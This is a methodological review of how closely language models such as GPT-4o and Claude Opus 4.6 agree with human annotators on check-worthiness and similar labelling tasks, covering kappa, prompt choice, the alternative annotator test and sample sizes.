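Step-by-step instructions did not consistently improve any OpenAI model's labels. GPT-4 agreed with the experts more when it answered directly than when it extracted facts, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did better without the checklist. Neither study tested whether written reasoning helps a model decide what is worth checking, because the checklist prompt did not have the models write out their reasoning and AFaCTA did not cover importance.

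Adding examples to the prompt had no consistent effect. Examples helped GPT-4 in Hebrew and GPT-4 Turbo on ClaimBuster, but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score on environmental claims. Ocampo and colleagues found little difference between prompts with and without one example per label across their twelve open-weight models, though some models improved and others got worse. On claims from hateful messages, Mistral 7B's match with the human expert rose from 35 to 41 per cent, while OLMo2 7B's fell from 39 to 32. The number of examples may matter less than whether they show how the annotators treated ordinary cases. The twelve in the Hebrew prompt came from real parliamentary speech, while the environmental prompt contained only two, one of them a borderline rejection.

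The best prompt also differs between models. Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 16 percentage points from the checklist, while GPT-4.1 lost eight. A researcher who replaces GPT-4o with a newer model therefore has to choose the prompt again, using labelled sentences that are not part of the final test.

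## Why the models agree with people less than people agree with each other

With their best prompts, GPT-4 and GPT-4o agreed with the Hebrew linguists only about half as well as the linguists agreed with one another. Several plausible explanations could be true at once. The best supported is that the linguists shared an unwritten sense of what deserves checking, which the prompts did not convey. Models also use the labels in different proportions from people, which lowers kappa, but this is partly because they lack that shared sense. The age of the models probably explains some of the gap, though the evidence is less direct.

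Missing context and a different way of reasoning about importance can explain individual errors but not much of the Hebrew result. General-purpose prompting techniques would have made little difference. The section first covers how far disagreement among people limits a model's score, then takes up these points in order.

### The limit that human disagreement sets

The three linguists in the Hebrew test disagreed with each other on some sentences, so no model could agree perfectly with all of them, but a model could have scored well above the linguists' own kappa of 0.58. They split two to one on 23 of the 56 sentences and were unanimous on the rest, so two of them picked at random agreed on 73 per cent. For that to give a kappa of 0.58, chance agreement must have been about 35 per cent. A model that always gave the majority label would agree with an individual linguist on 86 per cent of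 sentences on average, so its average kappa with the three would be about (0.86 − 0.35)/(1 − 0.35), or just under 0.8.

The GPT models also made mistakes on sentences that all three linguists had labelled alike. With definitions in its prompt, GPT-4o missed the majority label on 29 sentences. The linguists had split on only 23, so at least six of its mistakes were on sentences where they agreed. With only the label names in the prompt, it made at least 12 such mistakes. GPT-4 and GPT-4o probably also made some when the prompt included labelled examples. They missed 22 and 23 sentences, few enough that the linguists could have split on all of them, but the models' average kappa with the linguists would then probably have been about 0.4 rather than 0.25.

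Ocampo and colleagues tested more directly whether a model's disagreements with people are reasonable differences of opinion. They gave a human expert and the open model OLMo2-32B the same instructions and definitions for labelling claims from the extremist forum. A second expert then settled the 754 disputed claims, seeing both labels in random order without knowing which came from the model. The second expert chose the human's label 589 times (78 per cent) and the model's 138 times (18 per cent). If both labels had usually been defensible, the split should have been more even. However, the two experts may have shared labelling habits that were not in the guidelines.

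### An unwritten threshold for what deserves checking

Annotators learn to tell important claims from trivial ones partly through practice, corrections and discussion, and much of what they learn never gets into the guidelines. If so, people who have only read the guidelines should agree less than people who have also discussed them.

In *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), trained people agreed more on a related task after discussing their disagreements. Eight trained student assistants marked which replies to misleading posts rebutted the post with a reason or evidence. The written criteria were detailed, yet kappa on the first 100 replies was only 0.43. The students then discussed their disagreements, which were mostly about telling a bare denial from one with evidence, and the researchers showed them examples of good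 reasons. Kappa on the full set of 500 replies was 0.61. That set included the first 100, so part of the rise may come from labelling the same replies twice.

A model should likewise do well when its prompt contains the whole standard and badly when people also apply parts of the standard that the prompt leaves out. Hyeamang, Sekhar and colleagues (2025), in *AI's ability to interpret unlabeled anatomy images and supplement educational research*, tested both cases with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions about anatomical images, and pairs of anatomists scored each answer from 0 to 2 for factual accuracy and for superfluity, meaning unnecessary content. o1-preview then scored the same answers.

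o1-preview had a rubric and the textbook answer when it scored factual accuracy, and its kappa with individual anatomists was 0.63 to 0.83. It had neither a rubric nor examples for superfluity, and kappa was only 0.07 to 0.19. The paper gives higher kappas of 0.25 and 0.30 for superfluity, but these measure agreement among three raters, including the anatomists' agreement with each other. o1-preview gave the same superfluity score as an anatomist on 42 to 51 per cent of answers. The kappas imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on 34 to 40 per cent.

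The anatomists had no textbook answer for superfluity either, but they had piloted the scale, and agreement within the two pairs was 0.62 and 0.64. As with Hebrew, the trained people agreed moderately to substantially with each other and very little with the model.

However, the two judgements differ in more than the rubric. Comparing an answer with a textbook is close to matching two texts, so the study does not show that a good rubric for superfluity would have closed the gap.

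A study of psychiatric notes is better evidence on that point because severity of illness, like importance, is an overall impression. In *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes*, Li, Zirikly and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate patients' depression from 1 to 7. They first rated 70 practice notes by a published rubric and discussed the ten on which any two of them differed by at least two points. The researchers wrote GPT-4o's prompt from the same rubric.

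In trial runs on the practice notes, Li and colleagues noticed that the prompt did not cover patients who had been depressed for weeks but were improving. They added an instruction to prioritise the patient's current state, a rule the psychiatrists already followed.

On 77 new notes, GPT-4o's weighted kappa with individual psychiatrists ranged from 0.70 to 0.83, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 between psychiatrists. Adding six example notes to the prompt did not help; the highest kappa with any one psychiatrist fell from 0.83 to 0.78. Li and colleagues call the prompt without examples "zero-shot", but it contains the rubric, so it corresponds to the instruction prompt in the Hebrew study.

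The depression scores look better than the Hebrew ones partly because weighted kappa gives credit for near misses, and all but one of GPT-4o's misses were by a single point. GPT-4o matched the psychiatrists' average score, rounded to a whole number, on 46 of the 77 notes. That 60 per cent is about the same as the best accuracy in Hebrew, though with seven possible scores instead of three labels. The useful comparison is therefore between people and the model within each study.

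| Study | What people and models judged | Standard in the model's prompt | Kappa between people | Kappa between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldin and colleagues | Check-worthiness, three labels | Short definitions, with or without 12 examples | 0.58 | 0.25 to 0.28 |
| Ocampo and colleagues | Check-worthiness, three labels | The same guidelines as people | 0.49 to 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Hyeamang and colleagues | Superfluity | No rubric or examples | 0.62 to 0.64 | 0.07 to 0.19 |
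| Hyeamang and colleagues | Factual accuracy | Rubric and textbook answers | 0.75 to 0.89 | 0.63 to 0.83 |
| Li and colleagues | Severity of depression | Full rubric, revised on practice notes | 0.77 to 0.78 (weighted) | 0.70 to 0.83 (weighted) |

The Hebrew study provides the strongest evidence for an unwritten threshold. Its small classifiers, fine-tuned on thousands of the linguists' labels, agreed with the linguists much better than the GPT models did. The labels therefore followed a pattern that could be learned from the text, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not learn it from the definitions or from twelve examples.

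Labelled sentences also help models much newer than GPT-4o. Amatya and colleagues corrected a model's scores by its average error on similar sentences that people had already labelled, which helped Claude Opus 4.6 more than GPT-5.2. With the ten most similar sentences, Claude's kappa rose from about 0.55 to 0.63 on the 2016 US debates and from 0.67 to 0.77 on the English texts from the 2024 CheckThat! competition (calculated from the published F1 scores). With only three, its weighted F1 on the debates fell slightly, so the gain depends on having enough relevant labels.

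### Labels in different proportions

When a model and a person use a label at very different rates, their maximum possible kappa is low, however well the model understands the sentences. In Amatya and colleagues' study, the small model Gemma 3 4B marked 66 per cent of the debate sentences as check-worthy, while people marked 26 per cent. Even if Gemma had found every sentence that people marked, it would have wrongly marked about 40 per cent of all the sentences. Its accuracy could therefore have been at most 61 per cent, and its kappa at most 0.32. Its actual kappa was about 0.22.

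The published scores are enough to estimate the same figures for the other models:

| Model | Debates: share marked check-worthy (people: 26%) | Debates: kappa | CheckThat!: share marked check-worthy (people: 34%) | CheckThat!: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 0.59 | 25% | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% | 0.55 | 24% | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned production classifier | 9% | 0.43 | 13% | 0.44 |
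| Gemma 3 4B | 66% | 0.22 | 58% | 0.40 |

On the debates, the further the share of sentences a model marked as check-worthy was from people's share, the lower its kappa. The order is nearly the same on the CheckThat! texts. With only four models, this could be a coincidence, and a stronger model may be better at both. But Claude's errors on the debates look like those of a strict annotator rather than a confused one. People also marked about nine in ten of the sentences it marked as check-worthy, but it found only about half of the sentences they marked.

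Random variation in the output does not seem to cause the models' lower agreement with people. When Amatya and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.1, Gemma's scores hardly changed, and they concluded that the bias is built into the model.

With three labels, the disagreement is mostly over the middle one, "unimportant factual". The open models that Ocampo and colleagues tested tended to use "non-factual" too often and "unimportant factual" too rarely. OLMo2-32B, the model that agreed best with the first expert, matched that expert on 75 to 83 per cent of the non-factual claims and 62 to 70 per cent of the check-worthy ones, but only 26 to 28 per cent of the unimportant factual ones. Llama 70B matched the expert on 98 to 99 per cent of the non-factual claims but only about a fifth of the unimportant factual ones.

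To use the middle label, an annotator has to recognise a factual claim and then decide that it does not matter enough to check. The mismatch in label proportions therefore comes partly from the unwritten threshold for what matters enough. It does not fully explain the low agreement, because when GPT-4o was given labelled examples in Hebrew, it seems to have used each of the three labels about as often as the linguists did, and its kappa was still 0.25.

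### Older models

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old, and newer models score higher. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached kappas of 0.55 to 0.67, more than double the Hebrew ones, and stronger models have since replaced both. However, a high kappa was easier to reach in those two tests because they had only two labels, used English text and scored the models against a single settled label for each sentence.

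GPT-4 did about as well on the governors' speeches, where it only had to judge verifiability and had an average kappa of 0.615 with the experts. Part of the apparent progress since then may therefore come from differences in the task rather than better models. In Hyben and colleagues' multilingual test, the newer GPT-4.1 did better than GPT-4o with the short prompt but worse with the checklist.

Results from the CheckThat! competitions are also mixed. Ocampo and colleagues report that teams have entered prompted language models since 2023 and that fine-tuned systems consistently beat them up to 2024. On the 2024 English texts, however, Amatya and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did much better than the fine-tuned classifier they tested. That classifier is multilingual and comes from a company's product, and Amatya and colleagues note that a model built for a single language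 might do better.

Zhang and colleagues' study of replies on X tested models from late 2025. Claude 4.5 reached a kappa of 0.66 with the students' pooled labels, Gemini 3 reached 0.60, GPT-5 0.54 and DeepSeek-V3.2 0.50. The students' kappa with one another was 0.61, so the best of these models appear to match trained people.

There are two reasons not to apply this result to check-worthiness. The models only had to recognise whether a reply disputes a post and gives a reason, not judge whether anything was important. Zhang and colleagues also scored them against the pooled opinion of eight people, which is easier to match than one person's labels. Accuracy was less informative than kappa here because only about 15 per cent of replies counted as rebuttals. A program that always answered "no" would be right about 85 per cent of the time, only slightly less often than GPT-5, at 88 per cent.

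The age of the models probably explains some of the Hebrew gap, but these tests cannot show how much. Running a current model on the same 56 sentences would be inexpensive and answer the question better than any of these tests. But the annotated sentences have been public since 2025, so a newer model may have seen them in training.

### Context that people have and models lack

Some claims are important only because of who made them or when. Hyben and colleagues list four grounds for calling a claim check-worthy: significance for public welfare, controversy, likely impact on opinion or behaviour, and a source with wide influence. A sentence on its own rarely shows whether the public disputes the claim, and it may not identify the speaker.

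The ClaimBuster annotators labelled Donald Trump's remark "I have no loans from Russia", from a 2016 debate, as check-worthy. The reason is clear to anyone who followed that campaign, but without the speaker and the year, the remark is a personal statement about someone's finances. Gemma 3 4B gave it a score of 0.30, below the 0.5 needed to count as check-worthy. Amatya and colleagues' correction then lowered the score to −0.33, probably because its labelled sentences came from the 2012 debates, when Trump was not a candidate and Russian loans were not an issue.

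Context can't explain much of the Hebrew gap, however, because the classifiers that Goldin and colleagues fine-tuned did well when given only the sentence. The linguists were native speakers living in Israel and would sometimes have known what a sentence referred to, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o can also draw on a good deal of information about Israeli politics. Adding the speaker or the surrounding sentences to the prompt helped with some of the English datasets and hurt with others.

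Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed more closely with psychiatrists on longer psychiatric notes. Its weighted kappa with the psychiatrists' average was 0.92 for notes of at least 1,007 words, the median length, and 0.72 for shorter ones. They suggest that short notes give the model too little information. But they didn't compare the psychiatrists with each other in each group, and the psychiatrists may also have agreed less on the short notes. If so, part of the difference would come from the notes and not from the model.

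If context does matter, researchers can supply it when the source is a conversation. *WildClaims* (2025), a study of factual claims in conversations with chatbots, gave GPT-4.1 the whole conversation when it judged whether a claim was check-worthy. The study adapted the prompts of Majer and Šnajder and of Hassan and colleagues to do this.

### Different reasons for calling a claim important

People and models may also judge a claim's importance differently. A person may consider what would happen if the claim were false, and so ignore an obvious joke or a doctored animal photo even when sure it is fake. A model may mark any claim that looks false or mentions a sensitive topic as check-worthy. If models share this habit, they should agree with one another more than with people and mostly err in the same direction.

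The evidence is mixed on whether models agree with each other more than with people. In Ocampo and colleagues' test, OLMo2-32B had a kappa of 0.47 to 0.49 with each of three larger models from other developers (Llama 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Command-R 104B), compared with 0.365 with the human expert. It agreed much less with some other models, such as Mistral 22B (0.24). In the study of replies on X, the four models' agreement with one another was 0.64, about the same as the best model's agreement with people.

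Gemma marked far too many debate sentences as check-worthy, and Claude Opus 4.6 marked too few. A general tendency to overestimate risk could explain Gemma's errors but not Claude's.

The psychiatric notes provide some evidence that models give too much weight to striking details. GPT-4o rated 22 patients as more ill than the psychiatrists' average and nine as less ill. Li and colleagues read these notes and found that the high ratings often came from one or two prominent findings in the mental status examination, although the rest of the note described a milder illness. These notes also often mentioned anxiety and treatment in hospital. A similar error in check-worthiness would be to label a sentence "worth checking" because it contains a number or the name of a disease, even though nobody would care whether it was true.

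A difference in reasoning is hard to separate from the unwritten threshold. If people ignore harmless jokes, they are following a rule that a prompt could state. Reasoning would be a separate cause only if the model still disagreed with people after receiving their full set of rules. The open models in Ocampo and colleagues' test had the same guidelines as the people and still disagreed with them more than the people disagreed with each other, which fits either explanation. Asking models for their reasons would not settle the question, because the reason a model gives may not be what determined its label.

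### Prompting techniques that work on any task

GPT-4 and GPT-4o might have been able to do the task with better prompting. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?*, using GPT-4o on six datasets from finance, biomedicine and law. The tasks included deciding whether a sentence signals looser or tighter monetary policy and which function a passage serves in a court decision. The prompt contained the full annotation guidelines, and GPT-4o's labels matched the experts' on 67.8 per cent of items on average.

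Tseng and colleagues then tried three techniques:

- **Chain of thought:** accuracy was 68.7 per cent.
- **Self-consistency:** the model reasons through the item five times and gives the most common answer. Accuracy was 69.6 per cent, at about three times the cost.
- **Self-refinement:** the model drafts an answer, criticises it and writes a new one. Accuracy was 69.0 per cent.

Self-consistency raised accuracy by five points on relations between companies and people in financial documents, but self-refinement lowered it by four points on contract clauses. Letting GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus discuss their disagreements did slightly better than the average single model but no better than the best one, usually GPT-4o.

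Changing the model affected accuracy more than changing the technique. With the plain prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy was 56.7 per cent, 11 points below GPT-4o's. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the models lacked the knowledge and reasoning ability that the tasks required. The techniques can only use what a model has already learned, and a model that has never learned where annotators draw a line will tend to draw it in the wrong place each time it answers. This is consistent with the results of Ni and colleagues, who collected repeated answers from GPT-4 and found that they often shared the same mistake.

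Tseng and colleagues describe GPT-4o as about 32 points behind human experts, but that is correct only if experts would match the reference labels every time. They do not report how often the experts agreed with one another, so the true gap is probably smaller. The gains from the techniques do not depend on how well experts match the labels. The best average gain in their test, about two points, would mean one more correct sentence out of the 56 in Hebrew.

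## How to compare a model with human annotators fairly

Many of the doubts about the Hebrew result come from how Goldin and colleagues ran the test. They tried every prompt on the same 56 sentences, did not report how often each label appeared, and scored the GPT models and the classifiers differently. More labelled sentences and some planning could prevent these problems. The steps of such a test are listed below, each with the error it prevents.

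1. Write down the models, prompts, measures and pass mark before running anything. GPT-4o's best Hebrew prompt depends on the measure, so a researcher who picks the measure afterwards can also pick the winner.
2. Give the people and the model the same guidelines and context. If the people could read a whole article and the model saw one sentence, a low score may only reflect missing information. Rulings from the annotators' training discussions belong in the prompt too.
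3. Use new or unpublished sentences. Otherwise the model may recall a label from its training text.
4. Have at least three people label every test sentence independently, and keep each person's labels. When only two people disagree, nobody can tell which of them is unusual.
5. Choose the prompt on one set of sentences, score it on another, and report every prompt tried. The best of several prompts owes part of its lead to luck with the sentences.
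6. Run all models and prompts on the same test sentences and compare them with a paired test. With different sentences, one prompt may win because it got the easier ones.
7. Run the final prompt several times and record the dated model version. A single run hides random variation, and a name such as "GPT-4o" covers several versions.
8. Publish the confusion matrix, which is the table of the model's labels against the people's, with intervals for accuracy and kappa. Accuracy alone hides a model that overuses one label.
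9. Score the sentences on which people were unanimous separately from those on which they split. A single figure mixes clear mistakes with disagreements that a person might also have had.
10. Score the people in the same way as the model. People look better than they are if their own votes helped to set the reference label.

### How many sentences

A researcher who expects an accuracy of p and wants a 95 per cent margin of d either way needs about

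n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

sentences. For an accuracy of 60 per cent and a margin of 5 points, that is 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.0025, or about 370. A margin of 10 points takes only 93 sentences, but a margin of 3 points takes about 1,025. The 56 Hebrew sentences gave a margin of about 13 points.

Estimating kappa takes more sentences than estimating accuracy with the same margin. If chance agreement is 0.40, 370 sentences give a margin of about 0.08 on kappa, and a margin of 0.05 takes about 1,025. Accuracy on the split sentences alone also has a wider margin, because there are fewer of them. If people split on 41 per cent of sentences, as the linguists did, a test of 370 contains about 150 split ones, which gives a margin of about 8 points.

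Testing two prompts on the same sentences takes less labelling than testing each on a separate set. Suppose one prompt is truly 5 percentage points more accurate than the other, and exactly one of the two is right on 20 per cent of sentences. McNemar's test, which uses only that 20 per cent, then has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with about 620 sentences in total. With separate sentences for each prompt, the researcher would need about 1,500 per prompt.

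A larger test set also reduces the effect of luck when choosing the best prompt. If five prompts all had a true accuracy of 60 per cent and their errors were unrelated, the best of them would score about 68 per cent on average on 56 sentences and about 63 per cent on 370. Different prompts usually make some of the same errors, so in practice the best score is inflated by less than this.

### Why people match a majority vote that includes their own

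When the three linguists split on a sentence, two of them match the majority label by definition. The average linguist's 86 per cent match with the majority label therefore depends only on how many sentences were split, regardless of how good the labels are.

Annotators can match a majority label more often because their own votes help decide it. Suppose three people each choose "yes" or "no" by tossing a coin. They all agree a quarter of the time, and otherwise two outvote the third, so each person matches the majority 75 per cent of the time on average. A model that also tossed a coin would match it only 50 per cent of the time, because it had no vote.

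A fair comparison leaves out one person at a time and scores both that person and the model against the others. A linguist who agrees with only one of the other two on a sentence gets half a point. The average linguist then scores 73 per cent, down from 86 against the majority label. By the earlier rough estimate, GPT-4o with labelled examples agreed with an individual linguist on about 54 per cent of sentences, compared with 59 per cent for the majority label. The gap between people and model is still large, but it shrinks from 27 points to about 19, so nearly a third of it came from the scoring.

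### The alternative annotator test

Even a fair comparison doesn't settle how closely a model must match people before it can replace one of them. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a statistical test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It checks whether the model matches the group of annotators about as well as one of its members does.

For each sentence, the researcher leaves out one person and calculates two scores. S(model) is the share of the remaining people whose label the model matches, and S(person) is the share whose label the left-out person matches. If two linguists label a sentence "worth checking", the left-out third linguist labels it "not worth checking" and the model labels it "worth checking", then S(model) is 1 and S(person) is 0.

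Across all the sentences that this person labelled, the researcher then calculates two proportions:

- ρ_f is the share of sentences on which S(model) ≥ S(person).
- ρ_h is the share of sentences on which S(person) ≥ S(model).

Ties count towards both. Because a model is much cheaper than a person, the test allows it to be slightly worse, by a margin called epsilon (ε). The null hypothesis is that the model is worse by at least that margin:

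ρ_f ≤ ρ_h − ε

The researcher gives each sentence a value of 1 if the person fits better, −1 if the model does and 0 for a tie. The mean of these values, d, equals ρ_h − ρ_f. With s as their standard deviation and n as the number of sentences, the test statistic is

t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

If t is sufficiently negative, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis, and the model "wins" against that person. The researcher repeats this for every person and corrects for running several related tests. The winning rate, ω, is the share of people the model beats, and the model passes if ω is at least 0.5.

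Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for trained non-experts, and 0.1 for crowd workers or whenever people agree poorly. They ask for at least three annotators and 30 sentences, and found that 50 to 100 sentences are usually enough.

An invented example uses the Hebrew set-up of 56 sentences, 33 of them labelled unanimously, and an ε of 0.2. The invented model matches the majority label on 42 sentences, more than in any GPT result for Hebrew.

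| Person left out | Person fits better | Model fits better | Tied | ρ_f | ρ_h | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | 39 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.002 |
| B | 10 | 6 | 40 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.039 |
| C | 10 | 2 | 44 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.17 |

For person B, d is 4/56 = 0.071 and s is 0.535, so t = (0.071 − 0.2) / (0.535 / √56) = −1.8 and the p-value is 0.039. That would normally be significant, but with three people the correction requires the smallest p-value to be below about 0.009, or the two smallest to be below 0.018, or all three to be below 0.027. The model therefore beats only A and fails, with a winning rate of one in three. With twice as many sentences and the same proportions, B's p-value would be about 0.006, and the model would pass with a winning rate of two in three. A model may therefore fail a small test only because the test has too few sentences.

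### How GPT-4o did

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets. The results below are for GPT-4o without labelled examples. ρ is the average of ρ_f over all annotators.

| Task | Annotators | ε | ρ | Winning rate | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two associated words | 8 crowd workers | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Emotional support in replies to queer teenagers | 4 experts | 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.75 | Yes |
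| Better of two chatbot conversations | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0.77 | 0 | No |
| Framing of climate news | 4 trained people | 0.15 | 0.92 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Quality of summaries | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0 | No |
| Quality of prompts | 13 trained people | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.69 | Yes |
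| Features of skin lesions | 6 trained people | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0 | No |
| Descriptions of abstract shapes | 50 crowd workers | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.2 | No |

GPT-4o passed on six of the ten tasks. The climate news task is the closest to check-worthiness, since trained people answered yes-or-no questions about political text. The four annotators' Fleiss' kappa was 0.57, almost the same as the Hebrew linguists' 0.58, and GPT-4o beat all four, so a model can pass even when people agree only moderately. The word-relations result is less reassuring. GPT-4o matched the majority label only 38 per cent of the time and passed because the crowd workers hardly agreed either (kappa 0.26).

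These results used all the available labels, more than most researchers could afford to collect. Calderon and colleagues repeated the test on five of the datasets with random subsets of three annotators and 100 items. With all the labels, GPT-4o had passed on three of the five. With the subsets, its average winning rate stayed above 0.5 only for emotional support, and for the quality of prompts it fell from 0.69 to 0.27.

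### Objections to the test

The first weakness is that a model can pass largely by tying with the annotators. In one part of the summaries dataset, 89 per cent of the majority ratings were 5 out of 5. Calderon and colleagues point out that a model that gave every summary a 5 would pass, since it would tie with the left-out person on at least 89 per cent of items. Mistral 7B had the highest ρ on that dataset, although its ratings hardly correlated with the experts'. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels, judging rarity by the majority label of the remaining people. Check-worthiness tests need this correction whenever one label dominates.

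The result also depends on ε, which the researcher chooses. Above 0.3, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset, and below 0.05 nearly every model failed. A researcher could also compare the model with careless annotators, who are easier to beat. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the annotators agree with one another and to justify their ε, but the test cannot detect careless annotators or an ε chosen to get a desired result.

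Omar, Dror and colleagues, including Calderon and Reichart, criticise the original test in *AltRA-Test* (2026) for requiring the same people to label every item, which is rare in crowdsourced datasets. In their version, which drops that requirement, they draw three human labels for each item, replace one with the model's, and check how far Krippendorff's alpha falls. They repeat the draw many times to allow for sampling error. The permitted fall is 10 per cent of the human disagreement, 0.1 × (1 − alpha), so the margin no longer depends on a judgement about how expert the annotators are.

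In simulations where the better annotator was known, this version accepted more of the good models than the original, without wrongly accepting more of the bad ones. It accepted 88 per cent of the better models with 100 items and 98 per cent with 200. Omar and colleagues advise against using it if the human annotators' alpha is below 0.2, because at very low agreement even a model that answers at random can pass.

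They also tested newer models on 20 datasets. With step-by-step prompts, 35 per cent of model-dataset pairs passed, and this rose to 47 per cent when each model used the prompt that suited it best. The dataset mattered more than the model or the prompt.

*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), which applied the original test to the grading of students' answers, is a stronger example of picking the best result afterwards. Only 42 per cent of 5,787 combinations of model, prompt and grading criterion passed, yet at least one combination passed for 90 of the 103 criteria. The paper presents the figure of 90 as an upper bound. With about 56 attempts per criterion, some combinations would pass by luck, and a teacher would not know in advance which one to use.

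### What the tests would show in Hebrew

With three annotators and 56 sentences, the Hebrew study meets the original test's minimum requirements, but running the test would also require each model's label for every sentence. To pass with an ε of 0.2, GPT-4 would have to come within one or two sentences of at least two of the linguists.

That is very unlikely. Under the same rough assumptions that gave 54 per cent for GPT-4o, the average linguist agreed with the other linguists more closely than GPT-4 with labelled examples did on about 16 sentences, and less closely on about 5. The difference of 11 sentences is 20 per cent of the test, which is equal to the whole margin.

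The newer version gives the same answer with fewer assumptions, if we use the average kappa in place of alpha. Since the linguists' average kappa is 0.58, the test allows a fall of 0.1 × 0.42, or about 0.04. Replacing one linguist with a model leaves one human pair at 0.58 and two mixed pairs at about 0.25, so the average would fall by about 0.22, to 0.36. Even if the model's true kappa were 0.48, the top of its likely range, the fall would be about 0.07, which is still too large.

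### A working design: the WSF-ARG+ dataset

Ocampo and colleagues had a model and an expert label claims, and a second expert settled their disagreements without knowing which label was the model's. They compared the results with labels made only by people. Their dataset, WSF-ARG+, contains 1,615 claims from 521 messages on the white supremacist forum Stormfront, 227 of them hateful.

The model was chosen from twelve open models with 7 to 104 billion parameters. Each labeled every claim three times without examples and three times with one example per label. The most common of the three answers in each setting became the model's label, and OLMo2-32B without examples agreed best with the first expert.

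Across repeated runs, even the least consistent models gave the same label three times on more than 70 per cent of claims, and the share of labels matching the expert usually varied by less than one percentage point. Changing the prompt had a much larger effect on some models. Adding one example per label reduced Command-R 104B's match with the expert on claims from hateful messages from 55 to 32 per cent, and OLMo2-32B's from 59 to 51. The examples generally made the models more consistent between runs, so choosing the prompt by consistency would have meant choosing the worse one.

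Three experts, including the first one, also labelled every claim, and a fourth settled the 73 claims on which all three differed. The model did not reach the level of the people:

| Labels | OLMo2-32B and the first expert: kappa | Between experts: kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.365 | 0.485 to 0.571 |
| Two (check-worthy or not) | 0.483 | 0.545 to 0.627 |

The combined process agreed with the all-human labels at a kappa of 0.800 with three labels and 0.815 with two. Ocampo and colleagues conclude that the process saves work without lowering quality, but both sets of labels depend partly on the same expert. The combined process kept the first expert's label on 1,450 of the 1,615 claims (90 per cent), and that expert also had a vote in the all-human label.

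By a rough calculation from the published counts, a kappa of 0.800 means that the combined labels match the all-human labels on about 87 per cent of claims. The average expert matches the all-human labels on 83 per cent, and the first expert, who agreed best with the other two, probably on about 85 per cent. Adding the model and the second expert therefore improved on the first expert's labels by only about two points. A fairer test would compare the combined labels with those of the two experts who took no part in the combined process, and Ocampo and colleagues have released the individual labels needed for this.

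A model that replaces one of two annotators should be compared with a process in which two people label everything and a third settles their disagreements. Pairs of experts disagreed on about a third of claims, so that process would take about 3,770 labels. The combined process took 2,369 human labels, 1,615 from the first expert and 754 from the second, which is about 37 per cent fewer. It took 52 per cent fewer than the all-human process, which used 4,918. The model saves one full round of human labelling but creates more disagreements to settle, because it differed from the first expert on 47 per cent of claims. Some errors also remain, because nobody checks a claim on which the model and the first expert make the same mistake.

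### When the labels feed into research

Researchers often label text to compare groups, for example to ask whether one party makes more check-worthy claims than another. A model can be fairly accurate and still give the wrong answer. Suppose there are 1,000 sentences from each party, 30 per cent of each party's sentences are check-worthy, and the model finds 80 per cent of those. Suppose it also wrongly marks 10 per cent of the first party's other sentences and 20 per cent of the second's, perhaps because the second party quotes more statistics. The model is right on 83.5 per cent of sentences overall, but it labels 31 per cent of the first party's sentences and 38 per cent of the second's as check-worthy. This false difference is statistically significant.

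In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often conclusions drawn from a model's labels differ from those drawn from human labels. They had 18 models, including GPT-4o, label texts from 37 social science tasks, with at least five prompts per task. They then used both sets of labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups.

GPT-4o had the lowest overall error rate, but its labels still led to the wrong conclusion in 31 per cent of cases, averaged over hypotheses with and without a real difference. When human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one 26 per cent of the time. When human labels did show one, GPT-4o's missed it 32 per cent of the time and reversed it 4 per cent of the time. Even when the conclusion was right, the estimated size of the difference was off by about 40 per cent on average.

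For 94 per cent of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70 per cent. A researcher who tries several prompts and reports one can therefore unintentionally find an effect that does not exist.

Baumann and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because the type of prompt explained less than 1 per cent of the variation they could account for. But all their factors together accounted for only 15 per cent of the total variation. No style of prompt was reliably safer, although changing the prompt could still reverse a particular conclusion.

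The 31 per cent error rate partly reflects how the study counted errors. It treated the human labels as correct, but those labels also come from a limited sample, so a few different labels can change a borderline result. Error rates were highest near the threshold for significance. The study also removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed. Such texts are common in check-worthiness tasks, so the error rate there could be higher than 31 per cent.

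Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the models and prompts in advance and reporting the results from all of them. They found that 100 human labels alone gave false positives about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 30 to 40 per cent when researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. Statistical corrections reduced false positives, but some made researchers miss real differences much more often. Anyone who uses model labels to compare parties, such as those in the Hebrew parliamentary corpus, should therefore have people label a random sample from each party and check whether the model makes the same kinds of error for every party.
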